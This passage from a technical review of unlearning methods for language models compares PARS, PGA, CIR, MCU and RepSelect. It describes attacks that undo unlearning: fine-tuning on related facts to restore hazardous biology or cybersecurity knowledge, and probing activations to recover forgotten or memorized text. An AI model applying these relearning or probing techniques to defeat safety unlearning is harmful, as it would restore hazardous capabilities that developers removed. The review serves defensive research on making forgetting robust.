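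Ronchetti runs legitimate questions through the model and collects the vectors that enter a given weight matrix $W$. Let the columns of $V$ be the main directions of these vectors, enough to account for 95% of their squared length. The method then allows only updates of the form

$$W' = W + \Delta W\,(I - VV^{\top}).$$

The update has no effect on any input $h$ that lies entirely in the protected directions, because $(I - VV^{\top})h = 0$. Ronchetti edits the last quarter of the network's layers, where the protected directions take up only 8% of the dimensions on average.

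In the version with training, the forget loss is a bounded form of gradient ascent on hazardous text, so it acts on the output. Another version works without training, by subtracting the main directions of hazardous text from $W$, except for the protected part.

On Qwen3.5-4B, the trained version reduced compliance with hazardous requests from 22.5% to 3.9%, and the model still answered every matched legitimate question. But its accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. On Granite-4.2-3B, that accuracy fell from 38.4% to 28.1%, but the MMLU score also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%. SmolLM3-3B almost never refused hazardous requests before or after training. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers models towards refusals they could already give. The protection may be part of the reason, because it also covers any hazardous knowledge that uses the protected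 directions.

Ronchetti also reports that the Qwen model did not relearn the forgotten material during 100 steps of fine-tuning. This is only weak evidence that the forgetting lasts, because unlearning had lowered the model's score by just 1.2 points, or about 24 of 1,987 questions, which left little to relearn.

### Choosing which examples to remove

*Distributional unlearning* sounds as though it would match hidden states to those of a retrained model, but the distribution in question is that of the training data. Mohanty, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, ask which examples a developer should remove first when the aim is to forget a whole domain, such as toxic comments. Let $p_1$ be the distribution of unwanted text in a model's representation space, $p_2$ that of retained text, and $p$ that of the training data after some removals. The goal is

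$$\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\Vert\,p) \ge \alpha, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p_2\,\Vert\,p) \le \varepsilon,$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The remaining data should be far from the unwanted text but close to the retained text.

For a fixed number of removals, the best choice for both goals is provably to remove the examples with the highest ratio $p_1(x)/p_2(x)$, which are those much more likely in the unwanted domain than in the data worth keeping. Neither distribution is known, so the MAMUSHI method trains a classifier to tell the two groups' representations apart. An ideal classifier's score equals the logarithm of $p_1(x)/p_2(x)$, plus a constant, so it ranks the examples in the same order as the ratio.

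Mohanty and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with topics from a collection of newsgroup posts. They measured how much of the forget set they had to remove before the model's ability to predict unwanted text fell halfway to that of a model trained without any of it. With retraining, MAMUSHI needed 24% of the forget set and random selection needed 62%. With gradient ascent and a retain loss, MAMUSHI needed 21% and random selection 61%. With SalUn, MAMUSHI needed 36%, random selection 40%, and a standard method for choosing representative examples 35%.

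The savings are large for two of the three procedures, but the test allowed a lot of damage. A run counted as successful even if perplexity on retained text, a measure of how badly the model predicts it, rose to 5.6 times its starting value. Removing only the most typical examples also can't satisfy a legal request to delete every example. The method is best seen as a way to choose the forget set for one of the other methods.

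### Comparing the destinations

The next table shows how each target would change the hidden states at its own layer if training fully succeeded. "Separate" in the middle column means a probe could still distinguish one forgotten text from another.

| Target | Methods | Forgotten texts among themselves | Forgotten and retained texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random point | RMU, SRMU | Merged | Easy to tell apart |
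| Original state plus a shared shift | LUNAR, early version of RMU | Separate | Depends on the shift |
| Away from retained text | CLReg | Merged in theory | Easy to tell apart |
| Centre of a refusal region | Geometric Unlearning | Merged | Forgotten questions look like declined ones |
| Distribution in a retrained model | None of these | As in a model that never saw them | As in a model that never saw them |

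CLReg's loss does not directly compare forgotten texts with each other. But if the retained texts stay where they are, the same direction is best for every anchor, so complete training would gather all the forgotten texts there. Training stops well before this, since on TOFU and the news articles the spread within the groups was still several times the distance between their centres. The forgotten authors might therefore still be distinguishable inside their new region, but Tang and Khanna did not test this with a probe.

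Few papers directly compare targets for the moved hidden states. ROCR, the method in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025), normally moves the representation of a forgotten concept to that of another concept. Moving it to random noise or a refusal vector also made the forgotten answers less likely, but using another concept gave the most stable results and disturbed retained knowledge least. The paper argues that this is because a state the model already uses is a safer destination than an artificial one. This explanation is plausible and fits Avitan and colleagues' finding that edits work better when they follow the directions in which natural representations vary.

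A refusal target also makes the reply more honest. For this reason, ReVa, a variant of RMU described in *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), replaces the random vector with a refusal vector. A user may not realise that the model has lost something if it replies with gibberish or a confident wrong answer instead of "I don't know".

Someone who can read activations, though, could easily spot almost all of these targets. A random point is far from the activations of ordinary text, and CLReg deliberately moves forgotten text further from retained text. The activations would hide the removal only if their distribution matched that of a model retrained without the forgotten text. To aim for that distribution, a developer would have to know where such a model would place the forgotten text, and finding out directly requires the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid.

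## Can a model be trained against the probe that would read it?

A developer who doesn't know where to send forgotten text can still recognise a bad result, namely a hidden state from which a probe recovers the answer. Adversarial training turns this into an objective. The developer fits the best possible probe to the current hidden states, changes the model so that this probe does worse, fits a new probe, and repeats. If $P(\theta,\phi)$ is the prediction loss of a probe with weights $\phi$ on a model with weights $\theta$, the aim is

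$$\max_\theta\,\min_\phi\,P(\theta,\phi).$$

The probe has to be close to the best one at every training step. Suppose a layer represents the answer "yes" by the number 1 and "no" by −1, and the probe multiplies this number by a weight between −1 and 1 to get a score for "yes". The best weight is 1, which gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.31. The model can raise the loss to 0.69, the same as for a coin flip, by moving both answers to 0. But if the probe's weight stays at 1, the model can raise the loss further, to 1.31, by swapping the two answers. This makes the old probe always wrong, but a new probe with a weight of −1 can still read every answer correctly.

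### Adversaries that fail too easily

Researchers first used this idea to hide attributes such as race and gender. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while an adversary tried to predict the author's race from the same representation. A *gradient-reversal layer* between the network and the adversary allowed both to be trained at once. The layer passes the representation to the adversary unchanged but multiplies the returning gradient by a negative number, so each update improves the adversary and makes the representation less useful to it.

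After 50 epochs, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, which looks like complete removal because both groups were equally common. But a new classifier with the same architecture, trained on the same data, was right 56.0% of the time, compared with 64.5% without adversarial training. The method had removed some of the information, but much less than the adversary's accuracy suggested. Larger adversaries and groups of adversaries helped somewhat, but none removed all of it.

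Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues later qualified this result in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), finding that the new classifier did poorly on fresh samples and so had relied partly on correlations specific to one dataset. This makes the leak less useful to a real attacker, but an adversary's failure during training is still poor evidence that the information has been erased. Akbari and colleagues note that such adversaries are hard to train well, and they partly recovered protected attributes from language models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hide them.

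### Training against four heads at once

Reisizadeh and colleagues apply the idea to unlearning in a method called PARS (probe-adversarial representation suppression). Its probes are the same generative heads as in their tests. With $m$ chosen layers, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\Big[L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \frac{\beta}{m}\sum_{\ell} P_\ell(\theta,\phi_\ell^*)\Big], \qquad \phi_\ell^* = \arg\min_{\phi} P_\ell(\theta,\phi).$$

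Here $P_\ell$ is the average loss of the probe at layer $\ell$ when it predicts each next token of the forget text. The minus sign rewards the model for raising the loss of even the best probe. The forget loss is NPO, so PARS is an existing output-level method with an added penalty on the hidden states.

Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, this penalty has an upper limit if the developer fits the probes properly. A probe with all its weights at zero gives every token the same probability, so for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens the best probe's loss can't exceed $\ln 32{,}000 \approx 10.4$ nats per token. An outdated probe's loss has no upper limit, and the model could keep raising it without removing any knowledge.

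Reisizadeh and colleagues used layers 8, 10, 12 and 14 of LLaMA-3.2-1B on TOFU, and layers 24, 26, 28 and 30 of LLaMA2-7B on MUSE's news articles. Training took two hours longer on each than it did with NPO, and needed 50% more memory on TOFU and 15% more on the news articles.

The table compares the models before and after a relearning attack, in which the researchers fine-tuned each one for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set. Lower scores mean more forgetting. SAM is a version of NPO designed to make the result less sensitive to small changes in the weights.

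| Method | TOFU: before | After | News text: before | After | News questions: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 18.6 | 20.4 | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SimNPO | 15.6 | 22.4 | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| SURE | – | – | 0.0 | 39.5 | 38.7 | 49.5 |
| SAM | – | – | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 13.0 | 20.4 | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

PARS most clearly improves on the other methods in reducing recitation of the news articles. After the attack, it scored 26.8 on recitation (lower is better), compared with 39.5 for SURE, the next best method, and 41.3 for SAM. On retained questions, PARS scored 41.7, not noticeably worse than SAM's 42.6.

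The paper's introduction describes larger gains than its tables support. It gives reductions of 61% in recited text and 19% in answered questions relative to SAM after relearning, but the scores in the table show reductions of 35% and 10%. According to the introduction, PARS also achieves perfect forgetting on TOFU and cuts leakage over repeated sampling by 82.7%, but the model still scored 13.0 on TOFU. Its leakage score over 64 sampled answers was 73.7, which is 13% below the original model's 84.3 and 3% below NPO's 75.9.

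On TOFU, PARS was well ahead of NPO before relearning, but both were at 20.4 afterwards. Making the hidden states harder for the probes to read therefore gave no lasting advantage on that benchmark. Resistance to automatically optimised prompts improved only slightly on both benchmarks.

PARS also gave the forgotten TOFU text a very unusual likelihood. Reisizadeh and colleagues used a membership test that measures how probable a text's least likely tokens are, compared with the model's other options at the same positions. The original model scored −1.8 and the other methods scored between −3.1 and −6.3, while PARS scored −104.6. They count this as a success because a lower score means less memorization. But a model that had never seen the text would presumably score much closer to the other models than to PARS, so, as with CLReg, extreme scores might reveal which text was forgotten.

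The probing evidence for PARS comes from the same kind of probe it trains against. On the question about Paul O'Grady's stag party, for instance, the layer-28 probe worked on three other models but produced something about "Silicon Valley techies" for PARS. Layer 28 was one of the four layers PARS targeted. On the news articles, the penalty doesn't act directly on any layer before layer 24, so a probe at layer 12 or 16, or a nonlinear probe, would be a harder test.

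### Removing one number per layer

A generative probe uses every direction in which a hidden state varies. Rupa and Andy constrain only one direction at each layer, using the probe they developed to tell memorized passages from unmemorized controls. Their method is called probe-geometry alignment (PGA). If $\hat w_d$ is the probe's weight vector at layer $d$, scaled to length one, the penalty is in outline

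$$\sum_d \big\langle \hat w_d,\; h_d^{\text{memorized}} - h_d^{\text{control}}\big\rangle^2 .$$

This brings a memorized passage and its control to the same position along $\hat w_d$ and leaves the other directions unconstrained (511 at each layer of Pythia-70M). A second term protects the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Because the informative direction may change during training, Rupa and Andy refit the probe every 25 steps on Pythia-70M and every 10 on Mistral-7B.

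On Pythia-70M, PGA lowered the log-probability of the memorized texts by 3.25 nats per token, making each token about 26 times less likely on average. It raised perplexity on held-out text from 191 to 216. Training the model to say that it doesn't know lowered the log-probability by only 1.05 nats per token and raised perplexity more, to 241. Gradient ascent and NPO suppressed recall far more, but gradient ascent raised perplexity to about 10,200 and NPO to 491.

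To test whether choosing a direction matters, Rupa and Andy replaced their penalty with an isotropic one, the squared distance between the two representations in all directions. PGA removed 59.4 nats of recall for each nat of performance lost on held-out text. The best of four isotropic settings removed 8.96 nats, so PGA was 6.6 times as efficient. The gap is plausible because the isotropic penalty also removes differences unrelated to memory, such as those between granting and refusing permission.

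The size of the advantage is much less certain. PGA's ratio divides by a loss of just 0.055 nats, and it drops to 26.9 with another held-out set. The isotropic runs also suppressed recall more than PGA did, by between 4.27 and 5.58 nats, and removing the last part of a memory may do more damage than removing the first. On Mistral-7B, PGA suppressed recall by 2.63 nats with a loss of 0.72 nats, a ratio of 3.6.

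It is also unclear why PGA reduces recall, since projecting out the probe's direction at one layer had barely affected recall. PGA changes weights throughout the network over 200 epochs, so the loss of recall may be a side effect of those changes rather than a result of removing the direction.

The reverse case supports the same conclusion. In their small test transformer, Rupa and Andy applied the penalty only to the outputs of the three attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to recall. The model stopped reciting the secrets and its perplexity did not rise, but probes still classified 83% to 89% of the texts correctly.

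### When a score below chance is not a success

An early version of the PGA paper presented very low probe accuracies as proof that the method worked. On Pythia-70M, for instance, the probe's accuracy fell to 0.07, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A later version treats this as an error. A probe that is nearly always wrong is informative, since an attacker can reverse its answers, so the accuracy that matters is

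$$\max(\text{acc},\,1-\text{acc}).$$

The next table gives both figures from the revised version. The GPT-2 Medium result comes from removing two directions while the model runs, without training.

| Model | Layer | Raw accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test transformer | 4 | 0.189 | 0.811 |
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 0.107 | 0.893 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 21 | 0.061 | 0.939 |
| Mistral-7B | 24 and 28 | 0.417 | 0.583 |

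Rupa and Andy attribute the low scores to alignment reversing the direction of the probe. A simple swap, as in the "yes" and "no" example, would defeat an old probe. But these scores come from new probes, which would have learned the swapped arrangement and scored well above chance. For a new probe to be wrong this often, the passage left out for testing has to differ from its control in the opposite way to the training passages.

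This can happen with just three pairs of texts. Suppose the memorized texts lie at (1, 0, 0.5), (−0.5, 0.87, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.87, 0.5), and each control lies at the opposite point, so the first control is at (−1, 0, −0.5). The third coordinate is positive for every memorized text and negative for every control, so it separates the classes perfectly.

Suppose we train a linear probe on the second and third pairs and test it on the first. By symmetry, the probe's weights point along the average of the two memorized training texts, (−0.5, 0, 0.5). The held-out memorized text scores −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25 and its control scores 0.25, so the probe labels both wrongly. The same happens whichever pair we leave out, so leave-one-out accuracy is 0%, even though one coordinate separates all six texts.

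The probe fails because the first two coordinates add up to zero across the three memorized texts, so each text's coordinates point in the opposite direction to the average of the other two. PGA could create this balance because it trains on all the pairs together, including the one a probe must later classify.

Similar effects occur in other fields. *Supervised Learning and Anti-learning of Colorectal Cancer Classes and Survival Rates* (2013) describes a four-case problem where a learner trained on any three cases always gets the fourth wrong. In brain imaging, *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017) traces accuracies systematically below chance to a mismatch between an experiment's design and its analysis, such as a balanced design combined with cross-validation.

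The corrected score therefore also needs careful interpretation. In the example, reversing the probe's answers gives 100% accuracy on the three pairs only because the pairs balance each other, and a fourth memorized text need not follow the pattern. So an accuracy of 0.107 isn't evidence of erasure, but the corrected score of 0.893 doesn't prove that an attacker could recognise memorized texts that PGA did not train on.

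A practical check would be to rerun PGA for each pair, leaving that pair out of both the alignment and the probe's training. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* found that a similar change, correcting for confounding variables separately within each round of cross-validation, removed below-chance scores in brain-imaging data.

The corrected scores are harder to interpret with so few texts, because taking the larger of two numbers raises the chance level more when the sample is small. A probe that guesses at random on seven texts has an average corrected accuracy of 0.656 instead of 0.5. With thirty texts, the average is 0.572. When Rupa and Andy shuffled the labels and took the best layer each time, the 95th percentile was 0.929, so scores around 0.9 on seven pairs are weak evidence about whether PGA changed anything.

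### Probes that the training did not include

Rupa and Andy also gave an attacker eight types of classifier, including nonlinear ones. On Pythia-70M, the best corrected accuracy was 0.955 before PGA, 0.935 after the isotropic penalty and 0.896 after PGA, so even PGA lowered the attacker's accuracy very little.

PGA aligns only the representation of a passage's last token, so an attacker can average the vectors of all the tokens. A new linear probe on these averages scored between 0.914 and 0.955 at layers 3 to 5, and the strongest of the eight classifiers reached 0.979. PGA had left most of the signal intact at the other positions.

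Rupa and Andy then applied the same penalty to the averaged vectors. This multi-position version lowered the new linear probe's score to between 0.548 and 0.568 at layers 3 to 5, below the 0.656 expected by chance. It also suppressed recall more, by 4.84 nats instead of 3.25. This is the best evidence that PGA can defeat a probe fitted after training. But the penalty and the attack now use the same averages, so the model was trained against a probe much like the one used to test it.

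Outside those conditions, the protection weakened again. The strongest nonlinear classifier still scored between 0.702 and 0.789 at the same layers, and at the last layer accuracy returned to 0.929. The multi-position version also had a loss on held-out text 0.324 nats higher than the original, which corresponds to a perplexity about 38% higher. Including the increase in loss from the original version, the method achieved roughly 11 to 13 nats of suppression for each nat of added loss. This is not much better than the 8.96 of the best isotropic setting, which suppressed recall by a similar amount.

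Rupa and Andy aligned five of Mistral-7B's 32 layers. Corrected accuracy at those layers fell from at least 0.988 to between 0.500 and 0.714, but a probe at a layer they had not aligned still scored 0.881. An attacker who has the model can probe every layer and keep the best result.

The material to be removed can also differ from the examples the probe was trained on. Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia-70M until it had memorized a new secret, then applied a probe trained on texts that the model had memorized during pretraining. At almost every layer, the probe did no better than chance on the secret, so there is little reason to expect that training against it would remove the secret. Conversely, Reisizadeh and colleagues tested PARS only on material that the models had learned by fine-tuning, so their results may not hold for material learned during pretraining.

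In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried to remove gender from word and sentence representations through adversarial training against nonlinear classifiers based on kernels, which are measures of similarity between points. The edited representations resisted a classifier that used the same kernel as the adversary, but classifiers with other kernels could still recover gender. They concluded that exhaustive nonlinear erasure remained an open problem.

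If adversarial training fully succeeded, the best probe of the chosen kind would do no better than a constant guess. This would protect the layers and token positions covered in training against that kind of probe, on data like the forget set. *LEACE* can guarantee this for linear probes because it computes the solution directly, while PARS and PGA depend on how close training gets to the solution. Training against a broader family of probes would extend the protection, but the best probe would be harder to find, and a poorly fitted probe can make an unchanged representation look safe.

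Training against a probe can make forgotten material harder to read for attackers who use similar tools, as the multi-position results show, but it gives little assurance against probes that weren't used in training. Someone who downloads the weights can choose the type of probe, layer and token position after training is over. To test how far the protection extends, a developer should therefore keep some of each out of training and use them only for the final test.

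## Which directions must change so that fine-tuning does not restore the knowledge?

Fine-tuning often brings forgotten knowledge back quickly, and CLReg and PARS only slow this recovery. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that current methods change the model in the directions that fine-tuning restores first.

In one experiment, unlearning lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 57.6% to 27.3%, close to chance. Fine-tuning the model on facts from four fifths of the questions then raised its accuracy on the remaining fifth to 55.8%, although the training text was chosen to reveal as little as possible about those questions. The fine-tuning must have repaired something that both sets of facts depend on.

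### How other facts bring an answer back

Each layer of a language model contains an MLP, a block that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another weight matrix. For one token, the gradient for a weight matrix is the outer product $g\,a^{\top}$, where $a$ is the matrix's input vector and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output vector.

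Suppose a fact to forget has the input vector $a = (10, 1)$ and another fact from the same field has the input vector $(10, 0)$. The first coordinate represents what the facts share, such as topic and sentence form. An unlearning step on the first fact changes its output in proportion to $a\cdot a = 101$ and the second fact's output in proportion to $(10,1)\cdot(10,0) = 100$, so it damages the second fact almost as much as the first.

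If an attacker now trains on the second fact alone until its output is right again, the correction is proportional to $(10, 0)$. This correction also reverses 100 of the 101 units of forgetting on the first fact, without the attacker needing the first fact.

Real gradients overlap in this way. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) reports a cosine similarity of 0.84 between the weight update for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" and the update for "The capital of Spain is Madrid".

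### The rate of recovery

Xiao and colleagues extend this idea to every direction in which the representations vary. They computed the principal components of the MLP outputs on the forget set. If $v_k$ is the $k$-th component, and $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ are a representation before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning, the share of the change that relearning reverses is

$$\text{recovery}_k = \frac{\langle h_u-h_r,\,v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u-h_o,\,v_k\rangle}.$$

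The first few components held most of the variance, and gradient ascent changed the representations mostly along them. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along these dominant components, but much less along the minor ones. The pattern was the same for NPO, RMU and a method called MLP Breaking.

Two theorems are meant to explain this. Let $\sigma_k^2$ be the variance along component $k$. The first theorem states that the mean squared change from unlearning is roughly proportional to $\sigma_k^2$. The second states that after $T$ steps of relearning

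$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $c$ is a constant. With $c = 0.01$ and $T = 5$, a direction of variance 100 is $1-e^{-5}$, or 99%, restored. A direction of variance 1 is $1-e^{-0.05}$, or 5%, restored, and would need 500 steps to reach 99%.

Together, the two results suggest that relearning can easily undo ordinary unlearning. If unlearning changes the first direction by 10 units and the second by 1, as the first theorem suggests, five steps of relearning leave 0.07 units of change in the first and 0.95 in the second. Those steps reverse more than 99% of the squared change, and nearly all of the rest is in the second, minor direction.

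### What the theorems assume

The proofs rest on four approximations:

- The weights change so little that the representations change linearly with them.
- A training step on one text changes the representation of every other text by the same multiple of that text's gradient.
- The gradients vary along the same principal components as the representations.
- The attacker's text has roughly the same components and variances as the forget set.

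The last assumption is reasonable when the attacker trains on facts from the same field. The second is much harder to accept because it implies that each step moves all texts, forgotten and retained, by the same vector. This would leave the distances between them unchanged and affect retained text as much as forgotten text, so the approximation leaves out the selective effect that unlearning is supposed to have.

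This approximation also doesn't lead to the recovery formula. If relearning pulls each representation straight back towards its original position, the approximation makes every direction recover at the same rate, whatever its variance.

An appendix to the same paper contains a sounder argument, about weights instead of representations. In its simplest form, suppose unlearning has changed a weight matrix by $D$, and the attacker trains the layer to reproduce its original outputs. The loss is $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}\lVert Da\rVert^2$ and its gradient is $D\,\mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}]$. If the layer's inputs have mean square $\sigma_k^2$ along $v_k$, each step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

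$$Dv_k \;\mapsto\; (1-\eta\,\sigma_k^2)\,Dv_k .$$

After $T$ small steps, fine-tuning has reversed about $1-e^{-\eta\sigma_k^2T}$ of the change, which is the formula above with $c=\eta$. The appendix version also includes the gradients $g$. A change lasts longest if it involves input directions that are rarely active and output directions in which the gradients are small.

This argument treats each layer separately and assumes that the attacker moves the weights back toward their original values. Still, it gives a clear reason to restrict which inputs a weight change responds to, as Sondej and Yang had already done.

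### Removing the common components from each update

Sondej and Yang's method, CIR, filters both halves of the update. It finds the common components of the activations $a$ on the forget set and projects them out, then does the same for the gradients $g$, and multiplies what remains:

$$\Delta W = -\eta\,(P_g\,g)\,(P_a\,a)^{\top}.$$

Here $P_a$ removes the mean activation and the top 24 principal components, and $P_g$ removes the mean gradient and the top 36. In the example, this turns $(10, 1)$ into $(0, 1)$. The update then has no effect on the input $(10, 0)$, so an attacker who trains on that fact has no damage to repair.

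Ronchetti's method, described in an earlier section, also protects certain input directions, but it takes them from legitimate questions. CIR takes them from the forget set, on the assumption that whatever many forgotten facts share is not specific to any of them. Sondej and Yang recompute the components after every epoch. They found little difference in results when removing between 12 and 48 of either kind.

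They pair the filter with MLP Breaking, a loss on the output of each MLP before the model adds it to the running hidden state:

$$L = \frac{\max(0,\;\langle h, h_o\rangle)}{\text{average of }\lVert h_o\rVert^2}.$$

The inner product of the output $h$ and the original output $h_o$ falls to zero when the two are perpendicular. An earlier method, circuit breakers, used cosine similarity, which a model can also lower by adding a large random vector. Sondej and Yang found that using the inner product caused much less damage for the same amount of forgetting.

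Sondej and Yang report that on Llama-3.1-8B, CIR reduced accuracy after relearning over 30 times as much as circuit breakers did, on both biology and cybersecurity questions. A workshop abstract for *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* gives 30 times for biology but 6 times for cybersecurity. These ratios are unstable because the baselines reduced accuracy so little. When Sondej and Yang stopped every method once its loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1%, no baseline lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, so they allowed the baselines a 3% rise in loss.

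They also propose a rule for when forgetting lasts. In 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same relearning attack, accuracy never recovered beyond its level when the loss on retained text first rose by 0.1%. What the model forgot before that point stayed forgotten. They picked 0.1% by trial and error as the highest threshold for which this held, so the rule may not hold as well for other runs.

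### Putting the restriction into the loss

Xiao and colleagues' method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the common components from the representations before computing the forget loss:

$$P_\perp(h) = h-\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\langle h,v_k\rangle\,v_k .$$

Here $v_0$ is the direction of the mean representation and the other directions are the top $K-1$ principal components. MCU can be added to MLP Breaking by replacing $h$ and $h_o$ with $P_\perp(h)$ and $P_\perp(h_o)$, or to RMU by moving $P_\perp(h)$ towards the random target.

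Suppose an MLP's original output is $(10, 1)$ and the first coordinate is the dominant component. MLP Breaking pushes the output in proportion to $(10, 1)$, so 99% of the push's squared length is in the first coordinate. MCU pushes it in proportion to $(0, 1)$, and its loss reaches zero at $(10, 0)$, where the first coordinate is unchanged.

The table shows accuracy before and after relearning, where accuracy is the average probability the model assigns to the correct option. The "Years" questions ask for the dates of twentieth-century events. SAM is the technique from the last section that makes a model less sensitive to small weight changes. Before unlearning, accuracy was 57.6% on cybersecurity, 64.0% on biology and 68.4% on Years.

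| Method | Cyber: before | After | Biology: before | After | Years: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 | 27.0 | 51.5 |
| With MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 29.1 | 57.5 | 29.0 | 49.5 |
| With CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 39.4 |
| With CIR and SAM | 26.2 | 28.5 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 26.6 | 36.9 |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

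MCU alone lowers accuracy after relearning by only one to four points here, while CIR alone lowers it by 12 to 29. Adding MCU to CIR lowers it by a further three to nine points.

MCU changes which outputs the loss penalises, but without CIR the weight update is still proportional to the full input activation, which lies mostly along common directions. This is probably why an attacker can quickly undo the unlearning by training on other facts.

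Xiao and colleagues write that CIR with MCU does better than every other configuration. On cybersecurity, however, CIR with SAM reached 28.5%, lower than the 31.6% for CIR with MCU. The CIR with SAM result appears only in their appendix.

The best evidence for the spectral account comes from changing which directions MCU removes. On cybersecurity, removing the top 32 directions gave 31.6% after relearning, and removing the next 32 gave 36.9%. Removing 32 random directions gave 37.6%, about the same as CIR alone, so removing arbitrary directions doesn't help. The order was the same on biology, at 26.4%, 29.3% and 29.7%.

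Differences of three points on biology are hard to trust, though, because the test set has only about 29 questions, a fifth of 144. Raising $K$ from 2 to 4 changed the result from 36.7% to 24.3%, and leaving out the mean direction gave 35.4%, worse than not using MCU. The mean may matter because $\mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}]$ includes it, while the centred principal components do not. More reassuringly, adding MCU to CIR narrowed the gap between accuracy before and after relearning in all six tests on two other models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

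### Are these directions also slow to unlearn?

If a direction is slow to relearn because the data varies little along it, gradient descent should be just as slow to change it during unlearning. In the first example, the filtered update moves the target fact's output by 1 unit and the unfiltered update moves it by 101, so the developer needs a filtered step 101 times as large for the same effect.

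Xiao and colleagues do not answer this objection directly, but they do report how many more training steps MCU needs. They compared checkpoints with almost the same accuracy before relearning. On cybersecurity, CIR took 96 steps to reach its checkpoint, and CIR with MCU took 208. On biology, they took 154 and 231. Accuracy after relearning was still lower with MCU, at 32.6% against 38.9% on cybersecurity and 25.4% against 29.6% on biology. So the objection is right about the speed, but adding MCU at most slightly more than doubled the number of steps here.

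The developer can also take larger steps along rarely used directions, because damage to the rest of the model limits unlearning in practice, and changes along these directions do little damage per unit. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) tested this by confining the update to one band of principal components at a time, with the same limit on damage for each. Updates in lower-variance bands generally removed more knowledge before the attack, and the attack restored less of it. On Qwen3.5-9B, with text about animal abuse, updates in higher-variance bands removed more at first, but the attack restored more of what they had removed.

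An attacker could take larger steps too, so the defence needs some other asymmetry. Xiao and colleagues find one in the data. The developer trains on the facts to be forgotten, while the attacker has only related ones. Let $\rho$ be the share of the variance along a direction that texts on the same topic have in common. In a batch of $B$ texts, the ratio of signal to noise in the attacker's gradient is about

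$$\sqrt{\frac{B\rho}{1-\rho}} .$$

For 16 texts, this is 12 when $\rho = 0.9$ and 0.4 when $\rho = 0.01$. In minor directions, where $\rho$ is small, the gradients from different facts mostly cancel.

The paper's conclusion that no amount of training on related data can reliably restore these directions is too strong, because the ratio grows with the amount of data. With 16,000 texts and $\rho = 0.01$, it is back above 12. The argument also doesn't rule out restoration by someone who already has the forgotten facts, but that person has little need to get them from the model.

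### RepSelect

*RepSelect* develops CIR into a method that needs only one update. It works as follows:

1. Train a small add-on to the weights, a LoRA adapter, for one epoch on the forget set, so that the model readily produces the unwanted material.
2. With the adapter active, add up the weight gradients over the whole forget set to get one matrix $G$ for each MLP weight matrix.
3. Use singular value decomposition to find the strongest 512 directions of $G$ on its input and output sides, and shrink them.
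4. Remove the adapter and subtract a multiple of the filtered $G$ from the weights.

The adapter matters most for tendencies that the model normally suppresses. Without it, the gradient may target whatever harmless representations are active instead. Leaving it out made little difference on biology questions, but the model forgot responses about animal abuse less thoroughly.

CIR removes its chosen directions completely. RepSelect divides the component along each one by the ratio of its singular value $s_i$ to the smallest of the 512, $s_{\min}$, and does so on both sides. A singular value $s_i$ therefore becomes

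$$s_i\left(\frac{s_{\min}}{s_i}\right)^2=\frac{s_{\min}^2}{s_i}.$$

Singular values of 100, 10 and 1 become 0.01, 0.1 and 1. This reverses their order, so the strongest part of the update becomes the weakest.

Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect on four model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-V2-Lite). They compared it with GradDiff (gradient ascent with a retain loss), NPO, SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL, and stopped each method once it had changed predictions on Wikipedia text by the same small amount. After relearning, RepSelect's reduction was 8 to 50 times that of the best baseline on biology and 4 to 15 times on animal abuse. In a later version of the paper, which covers three of the model families and five datasets, the range is 4 to 40 times.

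This is described in the paper's abstract as a reduction in accuracy, but the measure is the probability of the correct answer, averaged over its tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B on biology, the probability after relearning in the later version is 16.8% for the original model, 14.8% for NPO and 3.8% for RepSelect. RepSelect's reduction of 13.0 points is 6.5 times NPO's 2.0. The raw probabilities are easier to judge than this ratio, which would have doubled to 13 if NPO's reduction had been 1.0 point and RepSelect's had stayed the same.

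RepSelect's advantage is smaller when the model writes its own answers. The share of the correct answer's words that the model produced fell from 28.3% to 16.9% with RepSelect and to 25.2% with NPO. RepSelect still did clearly better, but the model had evidently kept some of the knowledge.

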